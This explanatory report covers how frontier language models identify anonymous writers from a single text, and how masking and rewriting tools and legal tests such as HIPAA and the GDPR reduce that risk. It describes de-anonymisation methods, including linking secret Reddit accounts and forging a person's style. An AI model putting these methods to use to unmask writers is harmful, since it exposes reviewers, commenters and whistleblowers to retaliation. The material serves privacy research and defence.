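All these methods need a list of candidate authors and samples of their writing. The prompt in *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for recognising style, also relies on both. It contains 16 texts by an unknown writer, 16 by each candidate, and an instruction to disregard the topic. The newest models can sometimes name an author without being given either a list or samples, because their training data included a great deal of writing labelled with the writers' names or usernames.

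In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of unpublished work. She writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it needed 150 words of text. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that she got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programmers use, which suggests that the model did not get her name from her account.

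Piper has published extensively under her own name. Mills replied in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the models of the time could not identify a blogger with a small readership, and that at least one writer in Piper's niche had been mistaken for her. But Stevens (2026), who describes himself as a minor internet personality, reported in *Claude knows who you are* that Opus 4.7 reliably identified him too. These anecdotes could not establish how many people were identifiable from their writing style.

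### One text and no list of suspects

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of this ability. The researchers gave each model a single text and asked it to name the author, list its evidence and state its confidence. The models had no web search, candidate list or writing samples. The researchers used APIs to keep account details out of the prompt, because in an early run a coding tool had quoted the account holder's e-mail address as evidence.

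The largest set of texts was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference's programme, and only he had access to the reviews. Six people also contributed 398 of their own reviews.

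The other texts were public but recent. All appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have seen them. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its training data officially ends in June. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author:

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
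|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Reviews from six contributors | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Published journal reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers on language processing | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

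For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The ICML scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and Fable 5.2 scored 50.2% under exact matching. The result for journal reviews is low partly because a detector classed about half of them as AI-written. Without those, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers, and on reviews for the *Nature* family of journals it named 78%.

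On Reddit, the right answer was the commenter's username, which normally appears beside the comment anyway. But a model with this ability could also link a comment from a secret second account to the writer's main one, whose history may contain enough facts for a web search to find a name. The experiment used ordinary comments of at least 200 words, often from people who wrote regularly in the same forum. These are probably easier to recognise than comments from secret accounts, which the experiment did not test.

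### When to believe the answer

Fable 5.2 is right only 31% of the time, but an attacker can largely tell from its stated confidence which answers to trust. On the public texts, it stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. An attacker who ignored the rest would still have about four-fifths of the correct names. Only 0.3% of its answers combined a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more.

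The other models' confidence was less useful. At the same threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right just over half the time. DeepSeek's model gave most of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and about 7% of those answers were correct.

Asking the model more than once also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 five times who wrote each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same username every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. When it was wrong, it usually named someone different on the next run.

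These precision figures apply to the writers in this experiment. As with the matching attacks in the previous section, precision would be lower in a group with fewer identifiable people, unless the model also made fewer confident mistakes about the others.

### Writers the models have read

A model is far more likely to identify a writer when it has probably seen a lot of their work. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 2% of comments by Reddit users with no activity in the same forum over an earlier twelve-month period, 13% for users with up to 50 posts and comments, and 69% for those with more than 500. It correctly attributed 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and every story by authors with at least 10,000 ratings there.

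Nobody outside the companies can check what is in the training data, so Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of the stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by authors it rated unfamiliar. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named 76% of the reviewers it rated 3 and none of those it rated 0.

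The familiarity rating predicted success better than how much someone had posted. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher post count 78% of the time. People can therefore use the rating to check their own exposure easily. One model's ratings also predicted which writers another model could identify, although a newer model may recognise people whom today's models do not.

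Some of the protection for little-known writers depends on how much the model reasons. For Reddit accounts only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so these figures are uncertain. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was only 8% even at the highest setting.

A stranger using this method therefore probably could not identify the chemistry teacher, who has written only one forum post. But a manager at the school has years of e-mails from all 60 members of staff and could put samples of them in the prompt beside an anonymous complaint. The model could then match the complaint to the teacher even if its training data contained nothing about them.

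### Style or subject?

A model that names an anonymous reviewer may have recognised the subject rather than the writing style. Specialists return to the same problems, and few people may be qualified to review a given paper. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes Piper's argument that the pool of possible reviewers is so small that stylistic tics are enough to tell them apart.

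In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) measured how well models can identify a paper's author from its subject matter alone. They gave models only the paper's title and abstract and five possible authors from the same field. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, ranked the right person first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Chance is a fairer comparison than the twenty graduate researchers who tried the task, because they scored only 11%. The model did even better when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields.

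Desai and colleagues ran similar checks without a candidate list. For 34 recent papers, they gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. The model named an author for 12% of the papers from the keywords and for 53% from the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author for 76%. Much of the success on papers therefore comes from knowing who works on what, and the full text adds technical detail and citations as well as style.

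Subject matter explains much less of the models' success at naming reviewers. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% when it read the review itself. Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own papers, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of those who did. But only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews contained such a citation, and Fable 5.2 still named 17% of the reviewers who didn't cite themselves.

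The small pool helps an attacker who has a list of its members. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, except those who opt out. Adding that list of 3,672 names to the prompt raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. Only 84% of the reviews were by someone on the list, so the model was right about nine times in ten when the reviewer was listed.

None of these checks isolates style completely, because a review also shows what its author knows and cares about. In one *Nature Sustainability* review, Fable 5.2 based its correct answer on British spelling, slightly foreign syntax, a specialist argument about economic growth, and a remark that the reviewer was "primarily a wellbeing researcher". The argument narrowed the candidates to a few people, and the spelling and syntax ruled out most of those. Across the ICML reviews, correct answers tended to cite technical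 reasoning and references to earlier work.

### Rewriting, deletion and refusal

Rewriting a text in different words should remove much of its style while leaving its content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to disguise the author's style and preserve the meaning. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors. These are the averages for Opus 5.5:

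| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from six contributors | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Published journal reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

The results suggest that the model relied heavily on style in the six contributors' reviews and very little in the papers, where the subject remained after rewriting. This estimate is rough because a rewrite can blur technical details or leave some writing habits in place.

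Rewriting a text gives the least protection to the authors who are easiest to identify. In a test on 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the author in 32 cases before rewriting and in an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten stories, but it would probably have identified more authors.

Fable 5.2 named 3.5% of reviewers when a detector classed their reviews as AI-written, against 45% when it classed them as human-written. Letting a model write the whole review may therefore hide the reviewer better than having it reword a finished draft. But the two groups of reviewers may also differ in how well known they are. A conference that wants a human expert's judgement may also not accept a review written by a model.

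Deleting old posts does not change models already trained on them, because what a model learned about the writer is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Deletion might keep the posts out of a future model's training data, provided no one has kept a copy.

The companies could train their models to refuse, but Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 currently refuse fewer than 2% of these requests through the API. Refusals depend on the product as well as the model. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The usual reason given was the risk of naming the wrong person.

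Deliberate forgery could also lead a model to name the wrong author. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only their usernames. For 45% of the accounts that the model both knew and could identify from real comments, it later attributed at least one of two imitations to the target. Someone could use such an imitation to frame another person, so a model's answer is poor proof of authorship.

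### Why there is no span to mask

Before the tests, the researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names and other direct identifiers from the texts, much as a PII filter would. A filter could also mask every citation, which would remove the clearest clue in the few reviews that cite the reviewer's own work. It could also standardise spelling and punctuation.

The rest of the evidence is spread across the text. In the "of" example, the clue is that the word makes up 3.8% of the review instead of 3%, and no single "of" is more revealing than another. An entity-level filter could mask a word's frequency, or a preference for one sentence structure over another, only by changing words throughout the text.

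## How much masking and rewriting reduce the risk

An entity-level filter masks individual spans, while other software rewrites the whole text and can change clues spread across it. Comparing them requires a measure of how well the treated text protects its writer. Recall, the usual measure, can mislead because it gives every missed identifier the same weight.

Suppose a text reveals that its writer is a divorced woman from Rhode Island, born on 4 March 1971. One tool masks her sex and marital status, and another masks her state and birth date. Both have a recall of 50%. The first leaves about 40 possible writers, the number of Rhode Island's 1.1 million residents likely to share that birth date. The second leaves every divorced woman in the United States, more than ten million people.

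### Measuring the risk that remains

Krčo and colleagues built RAT-Bench to measure the remaining risk directly. They took 100 records from a public sample of US census survey data. They selected five facts from each record, such as state, birth date, race, occupation or marital status, and added an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a conversation that revealed these details, set in a doctor's appointment, a work meeting or a chat with an AI assistant.

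Three texts were generated from each record. The first states the details in standard form, as in "I am divorced". The second uses slang, spelling or pauses, as in "305 euhm 555 0198" for a phone number. The third leaves out the direct identifier and only hints at the facts. For example, a speaker who takes the BART to work probably lives in California, because BART is the San Francisco area's rail system.

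Twelve tools treated the texts, and GPT-4.1 then tried to infer the details from what was left. If it recovered a direct identifier, the person counted as re-identified. If not, the researchers used the statistical model by Rocher and colleagues to estimate how many Americans share the facts that GPT-4.1 had inferred correctly. Fewer than five people also counted as re-identification. These are the percentages of people re-identified, for a selection of the tools:

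| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GLiNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

When the text stated details in standard form, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations of ordinary facts. Detectors such as Presidio and Scrubadub often missed direct identifiers written in unusual forms. The figures for implied facts were already low before treatment, because GPT-4.1 could use the hints in only 32% of the untreated texts. Treatment lowered that by four percentage points on average, which is little more than chance could produce with 100 texts.

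Azure protected people best in the first two columns, but partly by masking harmless words such as "patient". In one text, a speaker complains about having to spell out a name, "S-t-e-l-l-a, then space, G-e-m-m-a". Azure masked "people", "one" and "roll call" in the surrounding sentences but left the name unmasked. GPT-4.1 masked more precisely but needed more computing power.

Krčo and colleagues chose people whose five facts made them almost unique in the country, so that differences between tools would show. These percentages therefore do not describe ordinary text. The researchers also did not try to name anyone, and narrowing someone down to a group of fewer than five people does not reveal their name. However, a newer attacking model might infer more than GPT-4.1 did. The researchers tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess.

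### What stays in medical notes and chats

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested a different attacker, one who already knows something about the person. They used fictional patient descriptions from American medical licensing exams and real conversations with ChatGPT. The attacker had three reworded facts from each record, of the kind a patient's colleague might know. Software searched the treated records for the best match, and a language model then judged how much of the original information the matched record revealed.

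The search found the right record for 92% of untreated medical texts and still found it for 79% after Azure had masked them. On a privacy scale from 0 (all information is still available) to 1 (none is), masking raised the score by only 0.11, from 0.15 to 0.26. The paper describes the masked texts' score as a failure to protect 74% of the information.

The 74% measures how much a person who knows three facts about a patient could learn from a masked note, not the share of patients whom anyone could identify. It counts every piece of information in the note, including test results that medical researchers need, and an empty note would get a perfect score. Comparing the wording of two texts is a poor test of privacy. A standard measure of shared wording gave the untreated medical texts a privacy score of 0.71 only because the attacker's facts were paraphrases.

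### One model attacks and another rewrites

In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) turned their attribute inference attack into a defence called adversarial anonymisation. One model guesses personal attributes from a text and explains which clues it used. A second model removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The process repeats on the new version until the first model can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds has passed.

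One commenter in the data wrote about walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show, which took place in Glendale, Arizona. An entity detector finds no place name to mask, but the attacking model can infer the city and identify the phrase that revealed it.

On 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure had masked identifiers in them. It inferred 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymisation, in which a model rewrites the text using explanations of how the attributes were inferred. When a model rewrote the text five times without those explanations, GPT-4's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher.

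Rewriting's advantage over masking was larger than average for precise locations. In cases where the city was known, GPT-4 still got it right 24.6% of the time after Azure's masking, compared with 1.3% after three rounds of rewriting. For countries, the figures were 59.2% and 46.1%. A city narrows down who someone could be much more than a country does, so rewriting removed the more dangerous information.

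Some correct guesses remain after rewriting because the topic suggests the answer. If someone asks which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after the rewriter has removed every other clue, because the rewriter cannot remove the topic without removing the question.

Fifty people rated the results from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 1. The rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's masked versions. The rewritten texts' meaning score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

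On Xin and colleagues' medical texts, the same method scored 0.53 for privacy, compared with 0.26 for Azure's masking, but an attacker with three facts still found the right record 54% of the time. The method also made the texts less useful. A model answered 69% of the exam questions correctly with the original patient descriptions, 67% after Azure's masking and 62% after adversarial anonymisation. It answered 44% correctly without any description, so rewriting removed more than a quarter of the benefit of having the descriptions.

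### One round on the teacher's message

Suppose the chemistry teacher's forum post ends by asking whether it is a mistake to teach your own children. In the first round, the attacking model might infer that the writer is a chemistry teacher in a small port, is over forty and used to work in fishing. The second model could then produce something like this:

> I teach science at a school in a small coastal town. My children start there soon. Before teaching, I had a different career. Is it a mistake to teach your own children?

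For a stranger, the anonymity set is now much larger. If the country has 400 such towns with five science teachers each, there are 2,000 candidates. If one in four had an earlier career and one in 20 of those has a child starting secondary school, about 25 people fit, whereas the original message probably fitted only its writer. But a parent who knows that the post comes from this school has only five science teachers to consider, and may know whose children are about to start secondary school.

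The new version also leaves out part of the question. The town has only one secondary school, so the teacher cannot send the twins elsewhere, and because they are twins, both might end up in the same class. Without these details, other users will suggest a different school. Another round of rewriting might remove the children altogether, and then nobody could answer the question.

### False details instead of vague ones

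The rewriter can also replace true details with false ones. In *IncogniText*, Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite each text as if someone with a different age, income or home town had written it. In their test on invented Reddit conversations, this reduced an attacking model's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with 43.2% for their own version of Staab's method.

The 7.2% is probably too favourable, because the same small model, Phi-3-small, both rewrote the texts and attacked them. When versions of Llama 3 did the rewriting, the attacker's accuracy was 13.5% to 15.4%, which is still low. But Wen and Li found that some models with web search treated planted contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

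False details can also reveal the true ones if a person posts often. Suppose the software sorts ages into five bands and, for each post, picks one of the four wrong bands at random. After ten posts, there is a 78% chance that all four wrong bands have appeared, leaving the true band as the only one missing. If an attribute has only two possible values, an attacker who knows how the software works can infer the true one from a single post. Frikha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest sometimes using the true value, as in the coin-flip survey about drugs, but they did not test this.

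The teacher's message might now appear to come from a former baker who teaches history in a market town with several schools. It reads naturally and misleads strangers, but the advice the teacher gets will be for somebody else's situation. Such changes would be unacceptable in a medical note or a witness statement.

### Rewriting on the user's own computer

If the rewriting model runs on a company's servers, the user has to send the company the original text, which discloses the information they want to hide (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Look Twice before You Leap*). A model on the user's own machine avoids this problem. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters rewrote texts almost as well as GPT-4, but few people own a computer that can run a model of that size.

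Smaller models often remove too much. When Duan and colleagues ran Staab's method with an eight-billion-parameter model, the attacker's accuracy fell from 44% to 19%, but the rewritten texts scored only 3.5 out of 10 for preserving meaning. The attacking model kept reporting clues that were hallucinated or revealed almost nothing, and the rewriter removed them all.

To fix this, they added a third step, in which the model checks whether the text supports each inference before changing anything. The score for meaning doubled to 7.1, while the attacker's accuracy rose only slightly, to 21%. Human judges preferred the versions made with the check to those made without it in 88% of comparisons. On posts about health, the check improved both privacy and meaning.

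Training a model on examples of good rewriting can also reduce the risk. Frikha and colleagues did this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. An attacker inferred 40.8% of attributes from its rewrites before the training and 18.1% afterwards.

### Knowing what to hide

In most of these tests, the software knew which attributes the attacker would look for. Staab and colleagues, for instance, gave it the eight attributes from their earlier Reddit experiment, such as age and location. Having twins is not one of the eight, so the software might have left in the mention of the teacher's twins.

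Krčo and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the adversarial method on RAT-Bench with different lists. The table shows the percentage of people re-identified:

| What the software tried to hide | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 kinds of detail in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
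| The categories on Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With a complete list of attributes, the method beat every other tool in the main comparison. With Presidio's list, it did worse than Presidio, despite using a far more capable model. Adding ten unnecessary attributes did little harm, so listing too many is much safer than listing too few.

A model can also draw up a new list of details to hide for each text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* introduces a method called AURA. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the writer. AURA adds these to Staab's eight attributes and masks the passages that reveal any of them. It then writes several versions of the masked passages and picks the one that reveals the least about the writer. If versions tie, it picks the one that loses the least useful content.

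The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews that Li's attack had already matched to a person or small group. Three models with web search attacked the treated transcripts, so the number re-identified is a range. The last column shows how many combinations of a fact about the interviewee and something they said were still recoverable:

| Treatment | Re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
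|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
| Staab's adversarial method | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA with Staab's eight attributes | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA with a list for each transcript | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The choice of what to hide affected privacy most. With the same eight attributes and the same model, AURA protected the interviewees about as well as Staab's method and kept slightly more information. Using longer, individual lists of attributes instead reduced the number of interviewees re-identified. The detailed instruction, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, protected people less than the short one.

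At least 95% of what the interviewees had said about AI remained recoverable after AURA's rewriting, but when AURA used the eight attributes, only about three-quarters of the facts about who they were did. That is fine for studying opinions in general, but it is a problem for someone who wants to compare chemists with biologists.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Staab and colleagues argue that better models need not leave writers worse off, as long as defence improves along with attack. Stronger models are better at inferring attributes from text, but a defender can use the same models to find the clues first. In their tests with five sizes of the Qwen model, each larger version rewrote texts with a better balance of privacy and usefulness than the smaller ones.

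Rewriting works for text that is still private, because its owner can use the best model available before publishing. Once the text is published, it stays the same while attackers get better models. GPT-5.1 re-identified 26 of the interviews that Presidio had masked, and the later GPT-5.4-mini re-identified 40 of them. Even after AURA rewrote the interviews using individual lists, GPT-5.1 found two to four people and GPT-5.4-mini found six or seven. Anthropic could publish a safer version of its interviews, but that would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

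New information can expose the author of an old post, just as a better model can. If the harbour town's newspaper profiles the teacher next year, a post that was safe when the teacher wrote it may become easy to trace. A rewriting model can search only what is on the web at the time, so it has no access to later articles or to what the teacher's colleagues remember.

Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing private information reduces the risk by an unknown amount, and that any claim of privacy based on it is always out of date. Experiments such as RAT-Bench now measure the reduction, but only for particular attackers at a particular time. The point about claims being out of date still stands, and AURA agrees that protection is hard to make future-proof. It advises publishers to test a release against several models and to tell participants about the remaining risk.

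Formal privacy guarantees do not easily solve the problem either. Xin and colleagues used differentially private training to generate artificial patient descriptions, which got privacy scores of 0.90 or more. But with these descriptions, the model answered at most 42% of the exam questions correctly, slightly fewer than with no description.

### Where rewriting is good enough

Some users only want to keep particular values, such as a name or account number, from an AI company. Jathanna's tool, which swaps identifiers for invented ones and restores them in the answer, is well suited to this. Its prompts scored 95% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 82% for prompts with placeholders. A language model that tried to recover the original values from 100 altered prompts recovered none. The test did not measure whether the rest of a prompt could identify the user, so it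 supports only the claim that the company doesn't receive the values the tool detects.

Rewriting is also a reasonable protection for casual posts, where the likely threat is a stranger or an automated search of the whole forum. These attackers will usually move on to easier targets, and the writer loses little if a joke about the Super Bowl becomes one about a concert. Each round of rewriting costs less than 3.5 cents per comment with GPT-4, and even less with open models, so a forum could offer it to users before they post.

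A company that wants to know what people use its chatbot for may need only summaries of their conversations. Krčo and colleagues tested a prompt from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. The prompt reduces a conversation to at most two sentences without proper nouns. Using summaries of 50 texts from RAT-Bench, the attacker re-identified 4% of people when the original text stated the details and 1% when it only implied them. A summary such as "a teacher asks for advice about having their own children in class" is enough to count how often people ask about work and family.

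An anonymous complaint to the school's management is much harder to protect. The managers know all 60 staff, and they can act on the complaint only if it describes what happened. If the teacher reports that a colleague ignored a gas leak in the chemistry laboratory, a rewriter can hide the mentions of trawlers and twins, but it has to mention the laboratory, which only a few people use.

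## Legal tests of anonymity

Masking and rewriting both leave some risk of identification, and for personal data the law often sets the test for how much is acceptable. If a text passes, the publisher can usually share it without asking the people it concerns, and most privacy duties no longer apply. Some tests list items to remove, and others require a judgement about whether anyone could still identify the person. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospitals and insurers use either kind, while European law requires the judgement.

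### Two routes under HIPAA

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained both routes in 2012 in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 types of identifier for patients and their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. They also include places smaller than a state, apart from some three-digit ZIP codes, and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must group all ages over 89 together. The last of the 18 types is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

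The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or combined with other information, to identify a patient. HHS takes this to mean "clear and direct knowledge". A hospital fails this test if it knows that a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, or that newspapers reported the unusually large multiple birth in the record. It does not fail just because its staff have read studies on re-identifying records.

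Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that "the risk is very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient. The expert must also consider "other reasonably available information" and document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. It suggests considering how rare a fact is, whether it stays the same over time, and whether it also appears in a source that contains names. A blood sugar reading may be rare, but it changes and seldom appears in public beside a name, so it is less risky than a birth date.

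### The European test

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by itself or anyone else to identify the person "directly or indirectly". The relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology. UK law uses the same wording.

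The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turns this wording into a practical test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*. The publisher imagines a motivated intruder, such as a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner, who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet and public records, and may question people who know that person. The information counts as anonymous if the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote", even if it is not zero.

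A lucky guess at someone's identity does not count as identifying them, because the intruder needs some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. But a guess about a person who is already known is personal data even if it is wrong. In the ICO's example, someone sees that a house sold for £500,000 and infers that its owner earns about £100,000. That figure is personal data whatever the owner actually earns. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company's estimate of a named user's age is personal data even if it is inaccurate.

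The ICO lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious sources an intruder may use. Krčo and colleagues read this as a requirement to consider the risk from language models. But the listing leaves open which model a publisher should test, whether the model should have web search, and how many attempts are enough. The experiments in earlier sections show that all three affect the result. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a data law passed in 2025.

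### One clinical note, two answers

The following invented note contains nothing that Safe Harbor specifically lists:

> In 2025, a 44-year-old organ builder crushed his left hand when a pipe fell during a church restoration. He went home early because his wife was giving birth to triplets.

A recipient will often know which state the hospital is in. Suppose the state has 50 organ builders, one in 50 of them has a child in a given year, and one birth in 1,000 is of triplets. The number of organ builders we would expect to have triplets that year is:

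50 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.001

The note therefore almost certainly fits only this patient, even without the injury.

Under Safe Harbor, the catch-all for unique characteristics probably doesn't apply, because other people also build organs, crush their hands or have triplets. The note then fails only if the hospital has actual knowledge that it could identify the patient, as it would if its press office had arranged a newspaper photograph of the triplets with their bandaged father. If nobody at the hospital noticed the story, the note passes, although the patient is just as easy to find.

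HHS acknowledges that notes about a patient's life may make the patient easy to identify, but it relies on the actual knowledge condition to address this. It allows a hospital to keep the words "Newark, NJ" in a note if it is unclear whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car crash. A model with web search could try each possibility.

An expert would probably not approve the organ builder's note for publication. The expert could change "organ builder" to "craftsman" and leave out the birth, or keep the details and let only approved researchers read the note on a secure system.

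The result would probably be the same under the European test if the text were published. A motivated intruder could search for an organ builder with triplets and find a local news story or the workshop's website. On a secure system, where readers cannot search or copy the text, the risk might be low enough for the text to count as anonymous.

Safe Harbor would also leave in many of the facts that Krčo and colleagues used in RAT-Bench. It would remove the day and month of birth but keep the birth year, state, race, occupation and marital status.

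The experiments in earlier sections don't show how often a language model could name real patients from notes that meet Safe Harbor. The masking tool that Xin and colleagues tested on medical texts did not follow the Safe Harbor list, and the health department's test of the standard used tables, not notes. A hospital could measure the risk by repeating the department's test on notes with a current model and checking the names the model produces against the hospital's files.

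### When identification becomes cheaper

Cost already matters under both judgement-based tests. HHS gives the example of voter lists, which were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina. The ICO says that as a method becomes more feasible and cost-effective, publishers should be readier to treat it as reasonably likely to be used. A language model can attempt identification for a few dollars, so publishers can no longer easily dismiss it as theoretical.

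An attempt to identify someone can fail even if it costs little. But for large collections, the ICO suggests considering the risk that at least one or a few people could be identified. The Anthropic interviews would probably not count as anonymous by that measure. However, Anthropic did not have to rely on anonymity alone, because the participants had agreed to publication.

An assessment can also go out of date as identifying people gets cheaper. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth, because the programme has become smaller and press coverage has made its participants easier to identify. Some American experts put a time limit on their approval for similar reasons, whereas the Safe Harbor list stays the same even when searching gets cheaper.

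The two systems also treat recipients differently. If a British organisation finds that it can identify people from supposedly anonymous data it has received, it must treat the data as personal and tell the supplier. HIPAA's privacy rule does not restrict data that has passed either of its tests, nor does it require recipients to promise not to re-identify anyone.

### EDPS v SRB

Text that is anonymous to one reader can be identifiable to another. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what this means in law. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced each name with a random code and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but had not told the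 commenters that it would share them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that coded data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If Deloitte could not identify the commenters, their comments might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. But the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, so it still had to tell them who would receive their data. The court also held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. It sent the case back to a lower court.

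According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), Deloitte had to lack the list of codes and also be unable to identify people by other means, such as cross-checking. This second condition is difficult to meet with free text, because a shareholder's comment might mention a job, a town and the size of a loss, and language models are good at comparing such details with other sources.

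Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) concludes in *Between Nuance and Caution* that anyone who claims data is anonymous apparently must show that re-identification can reasonably be ruled out. The court accepted that a means of identification does not count if the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant", so it did not demand certainty. Stalla-Bourdillon objects that the court considered only the intended recipient and not, for instance, a hacker who steals the data. The motivated-intruder test covers both, so it is the better guide for a publisher.

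### When is a model anonymous?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, applied the identifiability test to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are "insignificant" for every person in its training data: that somebody extracts the person's data from the model itself, and that the data appears in an answer, whether or not the user was looking for it.

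A company can support its claim that a model is anonymous by showing how it filtered the training data and how well the model resists attacks. It must consider people with direct access to the model as well as ordinary users. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) also refers regulators to criteria from 2014 for judging whether someone can single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. It expects most models to need a thorough assessment.

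This test protects people in the training data, but a model could pass it and still infer the chemistry teacher's age from a prompt. The EDPB adds that the GDPR still applies to personal data that a company collects when people use an anonymous model, so it would still govern what the company may do with the teacher's messages.

### Will the European definition change?

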